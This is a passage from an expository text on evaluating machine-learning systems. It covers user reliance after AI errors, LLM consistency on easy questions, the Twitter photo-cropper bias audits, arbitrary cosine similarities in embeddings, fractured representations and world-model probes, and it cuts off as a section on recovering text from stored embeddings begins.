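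A later experiment did not find the extra penalty for easy mistakes that this account predicts. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on a task with a 50-cent reward. The number of errors affected bids more than the difficulty of the failed diagrams did. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 when they were on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Failing to draw a few connected boxes may be less shocking than miscounting letters, and the pattern of errors was easy to spot in either condition.

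### Easy questions asked many times

The strongest current models get most such questions right. Kelly and colleagues built their test from questions that are easy to explain, need no expertise and make a model look absurd when it fails. Some involve editing strings of letters, and more than half include an image, such as a picture of coffee mugs to count. The test has 544 questions in 136 families. Each family has one original question and three variants that change names, order or layout but not the difficulty. People working without tools got 90.8% of the originals right, typically in about a minute.

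Each of 18 models answered every question six times. Besides ordinary accuracy, Kelly and colleagues estimated the probability that a model would get all four versions right four times each, for a total of 16 correct answers. If a model gets one version right on five of its six tries, its accuracy on that version is 83%, but only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four tries contain no mistake, so its consistency score is 33%. The family's score is the product of the four versions' consistency scores.

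| Model | One try | All 16 tries | All 16, maths and symbols | All 16, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 30.0% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when all 16 tries had to be correct. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were spread evenly over the questions, its single-try accuracy of 97.8% would give 16 correct answers in a row only about 70% of the time. Its actual rate was 92.4% because it repeatedly fails the same few questions and is consistent on the rest. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always failed and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

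Letter puzzles belong to the maths and symbols column, where the best models score close to 100% if they reason first. With little reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's score in that column drops from 97.5% to 55.1%, while its vision score hardly changes. The weights are the same in both conditions, so the maths and symbols score depends heavily on how much the model works out before it answers. Misperceived images caused 73% of all wrong answers.

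Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so these rates don't apply to everyday use. They tested people only once per question, and only on the original questions, so the study doesn't show how a person would do on 16 tries.

### Trust after a few exchanges

Most people form their opinion of a chatbot from only a few questions. A model that fails 45% of the time will still answer five questions in a row correctly about once in twenty attempts (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). To rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence, a user would need about 300 correct answers in a row, and the result would hold only for questions of the same kind.

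Success on one kind of question also doesn't carry over to another the way it does with people. Across 19 categories of question, Kelly and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects was among the best categories for people and among the worst for the models. Someone who uses an easy question to decide whether to trust a model with a hard one assumes that what is hard for people is also hard for models, but on these questions the models tended to do better where people did worse.

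A user learns more by asking about the task at hand several times, with the details changed. When one of the twelve best models failed on a question that came in four versions, it usually failed on only one version and answered the other three correctly on every try. In those cases, someone who tested one version at random would have had a three in four chance of seeing only correct answers.

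## Twitter's photo cropper and testing by ordinary users

Someone who tests a system alone sees only a few of its outputs. In September 2020, users of Twitter (now X) pooled their tests of the program that cropped photos for the site's previews, and thousands of others reacted to the results. By May 2021, the company had stopped using the program for most photos on phones.

### From a photo to a crop

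Twitter originally centred photo previews on the most prominent face. Twitter's *Smart Auto Cropping of Images* explains that the face detector often missed faces and sometimes found them where there were none. In 2018 the company therefore switched to predicting saliency, or how likely people are to look at each part of a picture. It trained the new system on data from eye trackers, which record where people look.

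*Faster Gaze Prediction With Dense Networks and Fisher Pruning* (Theis, Korshunova and colleagues, 2018) describes the method. A network that has already learned to recognise objects turns the photo into feature maps, which are grids of activations. A smaller network combines the activations at each location into a single score. The program blurs these scores and adds a bonus for places near the centre, where people tend to look anyway. It then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total to get probabilities. Suppose only two places in a photo stand out, two people's faces, with scores of 2.0 and 1.9. Their probabilities are 52.5% and 47.5%.

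The cropper then finds the point with the highest probability and trims the height or width to keep that point in the frame. If the preview has room for only one face, it always shows the one that scored higher. The activations have no labels such as "face" or "skin", so even Twitter's engineers could not look up why that face scored higher.

### Paired photos

On 18 September 2020, Colin Madland, a white PhD student, posted a screenshot of a Zoom call to show that Zoom had failed to detect a Black colleague's face. Twitter's preview of the screenshot showed only Madland, even after he mirrored the picture. The next day, the programmer Tony Arcieri put photos of Barack Obama and the Republican senator Mitch McConnell at opposite ends of a tall strip, with too much white space between them for a preview to include both. The preview showed McConnell regardless of which man was on top. Two days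 later, the post had more than 76,000 retweets, according to PetaPixel's *Twitter’s Photo Cropping Algorithm Draws Heat for Possible Racial Bias* (2020).

*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes how users then proposed explanations and tested them. McConnell wore a red tie and Obama a blue one, so in one test users swapped the ties, and the crop still showed McConnell. In other tests they varied the background or the number of people, or tried cartoon characters and dogs. The swaps ruled out position and tie colour as explanations for that picture. They left the lighting, expressions and contrast unchanged, so they could not show that skin colour was the cause.

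The Next Web's *Why Twitter's image cropping algorithm appears to have white bias* quotes a user who did not find the pattern when he tried photos of Obama, Raphael Warnock, George W. Bush and Donald Trump. Vinay Prabhu of Carnegie Mellon University ran a more careful test, posting 92 pairs of portraits with standardised lighting, position and expression. Gizmodo reported that the cropper chose the Black face in 52 pairs. A fair coin would land heads at least 52 times in 92 tosses about one time in eight, so the result is compatible with no preference. Gizmodo set the result aside because of the volume of informal evidence to the contrary. But that volume is a poor guide to how often the cropper favoured white faces, because people are much more likely to share a striking crop than an unremarkable one.

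### From 200 trials to 10,000

Twitter first responded that its testing had found no evidence of racial or gender bias, but that it had more analysis to do. Its post *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (1 October 2020) described the testing. Staff had combined two faces in one image and recorded which face contained the highest-scoring point, repeating this 200 times for each pair of groups. Twitter admitted that it should have published the method when it launched the cropper, so that outsiders could repeat the analysis.

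Two hundred trials are too few to detect a small bias reliably. If the cropper chose white faces 54% of the time, a test of that size would detect the bias only about one time in five. Detecting it four times in five would take about 1,200 trials.

Twitter's researchers found a rate of 54% in a larger study, *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021). They took photos of celebrities from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, and sorted them into Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For each of the six possible pairings, they drew one photo at random from each group, joined the two side by side and ran the model. They did this 10,000 times per pairing, which gives a margin of error of about one percentage point.

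| Comparison | Group chosen more often | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 58% |
| White and Black people | White people | 54% |
| White and Black women | White women | 57% |
| White and Black men | White men | 52% |
| White women and Black men | White women | 63.5% |

The users were right about the direction of the racial bias, but it was far weaker on average than the McConnell picture suggested. Some had also posted examples in which the cropper chose men over women, but on average it favored women.

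Yee and colleagues thought contrast might explain the results. Light skin stands out against a dark background, which most of the photos had, and dark eyes stand out more in a light face. When they scored each photo separately and compared the highest scores, the preference for white men became a preference for Black men, and the preference for white women shrank. The racial bias depended partly on what else was in the picture. They did not check whether the eye-tracking data contributed, and they call their explanations speculative even though they had the model's weights and code.

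In *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane later arranged portraits from the same collection in the format of Arcieri's strip and tested 500 images per pairing. The cropper chose the white woman over the Black woman in 409 of 500 images, and the white man over the Black man in 294 of 500. They found that changing the proportions, lighting or background could greatly change these figures, and warned that someone could exploit this to support whatever story they liked. When they tried Arcieri's picture on two rival systems, Google's cropper chose Obama, while Apple's model gave its highest score to McConnell's red tie.

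### Choosing a single point

Part of the problem was the rule that only the highest-scoring point counts, an effect Yee and colleagues call argmax bias. The scores of different faces in a group photo usually differ only slightly. In the example above, the second face never appeared, though it would have appeared in 47.5% of uploads if the program had chosen at random according to its probabilities. Everyone who posted the same photo got the same crop, so a tiny difference in score could determine whom millions of people saw. Yee and colleagues left measuring this effect to later work.

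The rule may also help explain why the standardised portraits gave such a lopsided result for women. Their backgrounds and poses are nearly identical, so a slight difference between the groups can decide almost all of the comparisons, whereas in more varied photos the background and pose decide most of them.

Random selection would have given the same photo a different crop each time, and sometimes a dull one. Averaging the top points could centre the preview on the gap between two people. Yee and colleagues preferred to let users choose, or to stop cropping. They argued that equal rates would not have been enough, since the meaning of cropping out the darker-skinned of two people depends on whether the post is about, say, software engineers or criminals.

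### Women's bodies and sponsors' logos

Users had also complained that previews showed women's bodies instead of their faces. Yee and colleagues checked 100 tall photos of women and 100 of men, and found that the crop was away from the head in at most three photos from each group. Those crops centred on things such as the number on a sports shirt.

Prabhu and colleagues instead collected photos like those people had complained about, which showed women at full length in front of logo-covered walls at award ceremonies. Twitter's cropper cut 138 of the 336 photos (41%) to the body, with rates at individual events ranging from 19% to 79%. In the examples they examined, the point the model scored highest was on a logo or a fashion accessory. Both studies concluded that the model was probably not selecting for women's bodies. Their rates differ because they used different kinds of photos, and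 the 41% rate is the relevant one for a woman posting from a red carpet. The problem was avoidable, since Google's cropper cut off part of the face in only three of these photos and Apple's model in none.

### Opening the model to outsiders

In May 2021 Twitter published its study and code, and began showing photos of standard proportions in full on phones. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) concluded that "how to crop an image is a decision best made by people". Twitter stopped cropping image previews on its website that November, according to Engadget's *Twitter has stopped cropping image previews on the web, too*.

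On 30 July 2021 Twitter opened what it billed as the first algorithmic bias bounty. Technology companies have long paid outsiders who report security flaws, and a bias bounty extends this practice to social harms. Twitter released its cropping model again and awarded $7,000 in prizes, according to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021). Judges awarded points according to the type of harm and also assessed each entrant's explanation of why the problem mattered.

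Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* reports that first prize went to a counterfactual test, which compares scores after changing a feature of the input. The test showed that the model gave higher scores to slimmer, younger, lighter-skinned and more feminine faces. Other entrants showed that it rarely chose people with white hair, and that it favoured English over Arabic script in memes and emoji with lighter skin. Twitter concluded that such biases often came from the eye-tracking data, a possibility that Yee and colleagues had not examined.

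These entrants did not have to wait for a scandal, but they depended on Twitter's goodwill. Kayser-Bril, in *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*, argued that the programme mostly revealed how powerless regulators were. By then Twitter had removed the cropper from most photos on phones, so further bad news about it would do the company relatively little harm.

### What ten thousand people contributed

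Shen and colleagues call this kind of investigation everyday algorithm auditing, in which people detect and question a system's harmful behaviour through their normal use of it. They argue that Twitter's tests missed the bias because people used the cropper in ways its developers had not anticipated. This explanation fits the red-carpet photos well but the racial bias less well, because the company had already tested pairs of faces and may have run too few trials.

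Most people who tweeted about the cropper did not test it. For *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023) collected 11,323 tweets about it by 10,160 people, about 94% of whom posted only once. They hand-labelled 1,800 tweets from this case and three similar ones, and trained a classifier to label the rest. About 69% of the cropper tweets were emotional reactions, 10% offered evidence and 6% proposed hypotheses.

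Li and colleagues think the reactions mattered because they attracted journalists and put pressure on the company. Their comparison with Portrait AI, an app that redraws selfies as old European paintings, supports this. Users complained in tweets that the app made people of colour look white. About 73% of those tweets contained evidence, though many people were just sharing their portraits. The complaints got little press coverage, and the developer added an apology to the app's description but had not fixed the problem when the study appeared.

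Someone had complained about the cropper in January 2019, when a preview cut off the heads of two women but not those of two men. Few people joined in, and nothing changed. Shen and colleagues could not establish why the 2020 complaint spread and the earlier one did not, but they suggest that the Black Lives Matter movement had made people more alert to racial bias.

### Private answers that change between runs

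The cropper was unusually easy for strangers to investigate together. Its output was public, testing was free, and the same photo produced the same crop for everyone, so anyone could check a claim within a minute.

Chatbots are just as easy to test, but their answers appear in private conversations and vary between runs. If a chatbot gives an offensive answer to a prompt one time in 50, someone who tries the prompt five times has a 90% chance of never seeing it, and may conclude that a screenshot of the answer was fake. An earlier case of private outputs was the Apple Card, which users accused in 2019 of giving women lower credit limits. Nobody could look up a stranger's limit, so the evidence was largely personal testimony. The publicity prompted New York's financial regulator to investigate, and it found no unlawful discrimination.

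Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, still list user audits among the ways to discover failures in deployed systems. They also note that AI companies are becoming less open about their models, and that a system's behaviour can change after release, so a complaint may be out of date by the time anyone checks it. They propose continuous statistical monitoring in response. They do not test whether ordinary users can investigate a chatbot together, as users did with Twitter's cropper. Users also cannot negotiate for the access that professional auditors sometimes get.

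Organised contests can give everyone the same data and a common way to score results, which informal testing lacks. Humane Intelligence announced a series of ten bias bounties, the first of which asked entrants to predict how a language model would respond to problematic prompts. But contest organisers choose the questions in advance, whereas Madland discovered the cropper's behaviour by accident while complaining about Zoom.

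## Models with the same outputs and different insides

Twitter's users could only ever test the cropper on a fraction of possible photos. But even a record of a system's outputs for every possible input would be consistent with many different sets of internal vectors. Some of the differences are harmless. For example, rotating all the vectors together leaves the cosines between them unchanged. Other differences affect which items appear similar, or how well the system performs when someone adapts it to a new task.

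### Two films and an arbitrary similarity

Streaming services and shops often learn vectors for customers and products together. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) analysed a simple model of this kind. In a film recommender, the model learns two vectors for each film. A customer's vector is the sum of the second vectors of all the films they have watched. The dot product of the customer's vector and a film's first vector predicts how much the film will interest them. Training fits these dot products to the viewing data without using cosines, but engineers commonly use the cosine between two films' first vectors afterwards to measure how similar the films are.

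For a customer (u₁, u₂) and a film (v₁, v₂), the prediction is u₁v₁ + u₂v₂. As with the word vectors that Carrington and colleagues stretched, we can multiply the first number of every customer's vector by some d and divide the first number of every film's vector by the same d. No prediction changes, because d cancels in the first term, and every dimension can have its own d. But the dot product of two films' vectors v and w changes from v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ to v₁w₁/d² + v₂w₂, and the lengths of the films' vectors change too.

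Take two films at (2, 1) and (2, −1) and a customer at (3, 2).

| d | Film A | Film B | Customer | Predictions for A and B | Cosine of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | (3, 2) | 8 and 4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (6, 2) | 8 and 4 | 0 |
| 4 | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, −1) | (12, 2) | 8 and 4 | −0.6 |

The service recommends the same films to the same people in every row. But if it used cosines to list similar films, A and B would be rated as alike in the first row, unrelated in the second and opposites in the third.

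Whether training leaves d open depends on its objective. Besides the prediction error, the objective usually includes a penalty that keeps the numbers small. Let X be the table of who watched what, A the vectors that make up the customers, and B the films' vectors. One common objective is to minimise

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

where the double bars with the exponent stand for the sum of the squares of all the numbers in a table, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A and B occur only as the product ABᵀ, in which d cancels, so every row of the example does equally well. The other common objective penalises the customers and the films separately:

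‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

Here d matters because training favors a smaller sum of squares. In the example, the squares of the customer's and films' numbers add up to 23 in the first row, 44 in the second and 150.5 in the third, so training would settle close to the first row (the exact minimum is at d ≈ 0.97). This makes the cosines unique, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are also the most useful. They add that the first objective often predicts new data better, so a company that chooses the more accurate recommender may end up with the arbitrary cosines.

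If the model has as many dimensions as there are films, one permitted rescaling gives a cosine of zero between every two different films, so no film counts as similar to any other. For a more realistic case, the researchers simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters. They used simulated data because they knew of no good measure of how similar real items are. Three moderate rescalings of one trained 50-dimensional model gave very different pictures of which items belonged together.

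The paper suggests training the model on cosine similarity from the start, or comparing customers by their predicted scores for all films instead of by their vectors, since the scores don't depend on d. It also suggests correcting for popularity before or during training, as word2vec does by using word frequency to draw its random non-neighbours.

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the proof but considers the warning too broad. If every vector must have length 1, the freedom to rescale coordinates disappears, because dividing one coordinate by d would change the lengths. But the training objective has to suit this constraint. Rescaling the finished vectors in the table to length 1 would not help, since the cosine already divides by their lengths. Steck and colleagues had already recommended training on cosines, so the two positions are closer than the papers' titles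 suggest.

The proof covers only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, because training usually penalises different layers in different ways, but they did not test any. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) proposes a simple check of whether cosine similarity is reliable for a particular text encoder.

### One skull, drawn in two ways

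The three rows of the table describe the same calculation in different units. Networks can also produce the same outputs through quite different calculations. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a picture of a skull.

The network that draws the skull takes a pixel's horizontal coordinate x, vertical coordinate y and distance from the centre as inputs, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running it once for every pixel produces the whole picture, so the picture shows the network's output for every input. Each neuron inside the network also computes one number per pixel, so researchers can plot its activity as a picture too. For example, a neuron that computes e^(−x²) gives the same value at x and −x, such as 0.78 at both 0.5 and −0.5, so its picture has left-right symmetry. Any later neuron that uses only this neuron's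 output and y has a symmetric picture too.

The original skull came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm then produced the next generation by changing weights in the parents' networks and occasionally adding neurons or connections. Nobody had set the skull as a target. Its ancestors became symmetric between the 20th and 36th iterations and looked like a face before they looked like a skull.

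Kumar and colleagues rewrote this network in the standard layered form without changing what it computes. They then trained a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, until it reproduced the skull. They used stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce the error. The two networks' pictures look identical.

The pictures from the two networks' neurons look nothing alike. In the evolved network, symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The whole network contains only 24 distinct pictures. In the trained network, the pictures are irregular patchworks, many full of fine patterns that don't resemble any part of a skull, and symmetry appears only in the output, after 12 layers without it.

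The researchers also varied one weight at a time and redrew the skull. In the evolved network, one weight changed how wide the mouth opened and another made an eye wink, while the rest of the image still looked like a skull. In the trained network, changing single weights distorted the image and broke its symmetry. The paper shows examples that the researchers selected and describe as broadly representative, and they also published the full set.

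The axes of a layer can be arbitrary, so a suitable rotation might have made the patchwork orderly. Kumar and colleagues checked this by plotting the directions in which the activations varied most, and by changing the weights in random directions, which does not depend on the choice of axes. The evolved skull still varied in meaningful ways, while the trained one lost its shape. They found the same contrast for two other Picbreeder images.

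### Fractured and entangled

Kumar and colleagues propose that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce a "fractured entangled representation". A representation is fractured if the network handles a single concept through several disconnected mechanisms, for example by computing the left and right halves of a skull separately. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, for example if changing the hair colour in a generated image also changes the leaves in the background. The researchers suspect that such representations make models worse at generalising, creating and learning, especially where training data are sparse.

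Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, connects this with the rescaling problem. Thomas argues that training for accurate predictions only partly determines a model's internal representation, so it creates little pressure towards one that people could edit piece by piece. The argument is purely mathematical, and Thomas leaves experiments to later work.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a network that draws one skull is a toy example. They trained it on a single picture, which can't show that mouths open or that skulls in general are symmetric. Training on thousands of different skulls might lead a network to represent symmetry once and reuse it, an experiment they suggest but did not run. The evolved network also had an advantage, because people had selected its ancestors over many generations and probably preferred pictures that changed in appealing ways. An older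 study they cite used the same type of evolutionary algorithm with Picbreeder images as fixed targets, and it produced networks much larger than the originals. That suggests the fixed target matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

Most of the paper's evidence from large models comes from output tests. In three tries out of three, GPT-3 correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but it gave a total of 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4o could replace every other number in a list but not every other word in a sentence, and it could draw a man with an extra thumb but not an ape with one. These results have other possible explanations. For example, the two replacement tasks are less alike than they seem, because replacing "I" with "you" makes the following "am" ungrammatical, whereas replacing a number doesn't make the next number wrong.

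GPT-4 adds up the animals correctly, but Kumar and colleagues point out that it may have learned either a single procedure for adding or just enough separate procedures to cover the common cases. Their hypothesis is therefore compatible with both success and failure on such questions, and only evidence from inside a model could count strongly against it.

The internal evidence from larger models is mixed. Research that the paper cites found that a Claude model added 36 and 59 partly by using a rough rule for numbers of about that size. But *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) examined language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and found that information about a word's context was less entangled in the larger ones. Goodfire found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once, which also suggests limited entanglement. Neither of these last two results shows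 whether a model represents one concept several times over, which is the fractured half of the hypothesis.

### From planetary paths to forces

Kumar and colleagues had to look inside their networks to find the difference. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model further on new tasks and looked for such differences in its answers. Two models that agree on the task they were built for may still differ on another, so new tasks can reveal more than further tests of the old one.

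Vafa and colleagues take their main example from the history of physics. Kepler could predict where planets would be because he had found that their orbits are ellipses. Newton's laws explained the ellipses and also applied to problems unrelated to orbits. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a model that predicts orbits well has learned anything like Newton's laws.

They simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. To represent coordinates as tokens, the way language models represent words, they divided each axis into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error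 from assuming the planets stay put.

They then fine-tuned the model, training its weights further on a small amount of data, to predict the gravitational force on a planet at each point of its path. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them, so doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. After training on the true forces at 1% of the points in our solar system, the model predicted the rest badly.

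In a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, the researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit the model's predictions. They ran it on five samples and got five formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include the distance. For comparison, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that bases each prediction on the two most similar known cases. The same program recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions in all five samples.

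A smaller test used three chatbots from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions from each of five solar systems, with the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict its size at the others. Most of the predictions were poor. But the chatbots weren't told that the numbers were forces, so they first had to guess which law was relevant. Their results are therefore weak evidence about current models.

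### The inductive bias probe

Any small set of examples fits many rules, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to pick some of these rules over others. A model that has learned that two situations are the same should treat them alike on any new task. Vafa and colleagues' inductive bias probe tests this by fine-tuning a model on many small, artificial tasks. The probe tests the model's outputs, unlike the probes that researchers train on BERT's vectors.

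The probe is easiest to follow when the world has a finite number of states, such as the possible boards in a game. The researchers give each state a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 labelled examples, and record its predictions for other inputs. They repeat this 100 times with new labels and a fresh copy of the model. Two measures summarise the predictions:

R-IB = how often two inputs with the same state get the same prediction

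D-IB = 1 − how often two inputs with different states get the same prediction

Suppose two games reach the same board by different routes. If eight of ten fine-tuned copies give them the same label, R-IB for the pair is 0.8. If two other games lead to different boards and seven of the ten copies give them the same label, D-IB is 0.3. Because the labels are random, even copies of an ideal model would give different boards the same label about half the time, so Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures to make 1 perfect and 0 uninformative. Both measures are necessary because a model that always outputs the label 1 has a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero.

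A planet can be in infinitely many states, so for the orbits the researchers compared the fine-tuned models with a method that received the true state. Their model often made similar predictions for orbits with very different states, and different predictions for orbits with nearly the same state. The result hardly changed when they trained a model only on systems of two bodies with comparable masses.

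### Othello boards

Before this, the best-known evidence that a model can learn the world behind its data came from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs flips them to the other colour. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues published a study of Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only on lists of moves, with no board or rules. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that their probes recovered the whole board from the model's activations. When they edited the encoded board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board but not on the real one. This is good evidence that the model used the information and did not merely encode it.

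Their probes were nonlinear, so the probes might have computed the board state themselves. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that linear probes were enough if the labels were "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared both versions with a baseline that uses where players have placed discs but ignores all the flips. For black and white, a linear probe labelled 74.5% of squares correctly, below the baseline's score of about 80%. For "mine" and "yours", it reached 98.6%, closing 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. Researchers have since found similar representations in models trained on chess, according to *MetaOthello* (2026).

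Other work on Othello-GPT suggests that it tracks the board with many narrow rules. One rule applies only when somebody has just played on A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. Kumar and colleagues consider this representation fractured, even though the model plays legal moves.

Vafa and colleagues applied their probe to five types of network trained on 20 million Othello games. They tested the networks on ten-move openings that were reorderings of one another. These openings fill the same squares, but the order of moves affects which discs flip, so a model could not tell the boards apart just by noting which squares were occupied. The paper's main text once gives the networks' share of legal moves as about 90%, but the detailed results give 99.2% to 99.9%. The table compares three of the networks with untrained copies. Its last column comes from a separate task, deciding whether black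 or white has more discs.

| Network | Trained on games first | R-IB | D-IB | Correct on which colour has more discs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (an older design) | No | 0.228 | 0.990 | 75.5% |
| RNN | Yes | 0.632 | 0.797 | 79.2% |
| Transformer | No | 0.708 | 0.843 | 75.4% |
| Transformer | Yes | 0.703 | 0.624 | 95.6% |
| Mamba-2 (a newer design) | No | 0.468 | 0.896 | 82.1% |
| Mamba-2 | Yes | 0.653 | 0.694 | 97.0% |

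The trained networks score well below 1, and Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks don't rely on the board when learning a new task. They think the networks group boards by which moves are legal next. The trained transformer's D-IB was 0.625 for boards with different legal moves but only 0.458 for different boards with the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the board itself, the boards they produced often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the same moves as the true board.

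This finding can be consistent with the earlier probes' high accuracy on individual squares. If a probe gets 98.6% of squares right and its errors are independent, it gets all 64 right only about 41% of the time.

The scores are harder to interpret. By these measures, training on millions of games made the transformer no better at treating equal boards alike and worse at telling different boards apart. But it also raised the transformer's accuracy at comparing the number of discs, which depends entirely on the board, from 75% to 96%. The scores also depend heavily on the amount of fine-tuning data. Going from 10 examples to 500 lowered the trained transformer's R-IB from 0.86 to 0.58 and raised its D-IB from 0.36 to 0.85.

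Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better scores did better on three new tasks about the Othello board. They give correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 between accuracy and a combined score, R-IB ÷ (1 − D-IB), but omit the signs. All three correlations are negative when calculated from the published tables, so networks with higher combined scores tended to do worse. Much of this is due to the untrained RNN, which has a combined score of about 23, while no other network reaches 5. The Othello scores are therefore poor evidence of how well a network will learn a new task about the board.

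### Did fine-tuning measure the model or change it?

The orbit result does not depend on these scores, because the force predictions were plainly wrong. Critics have instead questioned how Vafa and colleagues built and tested the model.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the 7,000 bins. Each bin's vector starts out random, so at first the vectors for neighbouring positions are no more alike than those for distant ones. In the released model, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from these vectors only roughly, with an R² of 0.86. Liu and colleagues argue that a model without an accurate map cannot work out distances or a law that depends on them.

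They trained their own models on simpler data, using plain coordinates instead of bins and adding noise to keep errors from building up. What the models encoded depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, a model's activations encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9), while with only two, they encoded the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). The models that used more positions also predicted the orbits more accurately, so choosing a model by its predictions would have favoured one that encoded Kepler's ellipses better than Newton's forces.

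Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object to the fine-tuning. They repeated the orbit experiment, but before fine-tuning the model they trained a linear probe on its activations without changing its weights. On new solar systems, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a probe on the raw coordinates. After they fine-tuned the whole model, its own predictions had a correlation of 0.05, and information about speed and distance was harder to find in its activations. If their model used the same bins as the original, the probe's result also counts against Liu and colleagues' explanation, because the probe could predict the force from the activations despite the poor map.

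Internò and colleagues attribute the damage to narrow data, since every star in their copy of the fine-tuning set had the same mass. A model can reduce its error on such data without tracking everything that matters in other data. This objection applies well to the test on our own solar system, which has only one star, but less well to the search for formulas, for which Vafa and colleagues say they drew the stars' masses from a tenfold range.

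Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it was before. Internò and colleagues' models predicted simulated supernovas badly, and a probe's predictions from the unchanged activations had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the gas's energy. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, so the model must have learned most of the information about energy during the fine-tuning used to test it.

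The correlations of 0.91 and 0.05 can both be right, since a model may encode the force and still not use it when it learns a new task. Vafa and colleagues argue that a probe could find many things in a model's activations but cannot show which of them the model relies on, and that what matters in practice is how the model adapts. The 0.05 should concern an engineer who plans to fine-tune the orbit model, but it doesn't show that the model had learned nothing about forces. The engineer might do better to leave the weights alone and train a small probe.

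The inductive bias probe also requires researchers to specify in advance which world model they are looking for. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa describes it as a test bed for problems where the truth is known. A model that does well on those problems would deserve more trust on problems where nobody knows the answer, such as predicting the properties of chemical compounds that no one has made yet. It is uncertain how much more trust it would deserve, because a model that has learned Newton's law from simulated orbits may still rely on shortcuts in chemistry.

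## Recovering the original text from stored embeddings

According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026), people assume that embeddings are safe to expose because they are only numbers that a person cannot interpret. This assumption matters most for vector databases, which store the embeddings of documents and return the ones closest to a query. Companies use these databases to let chatbots look up passages in private files, and often rent them from a provider that receives the embeddings but never the text.

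If the original text can be recovered from stored embeddings, the provider, a dishonest employee or a thief who copies the database may be able to read the files. Researchers use the term "inversion" for reconstructing an input from its vector.

### Guess, embed, compare, revise

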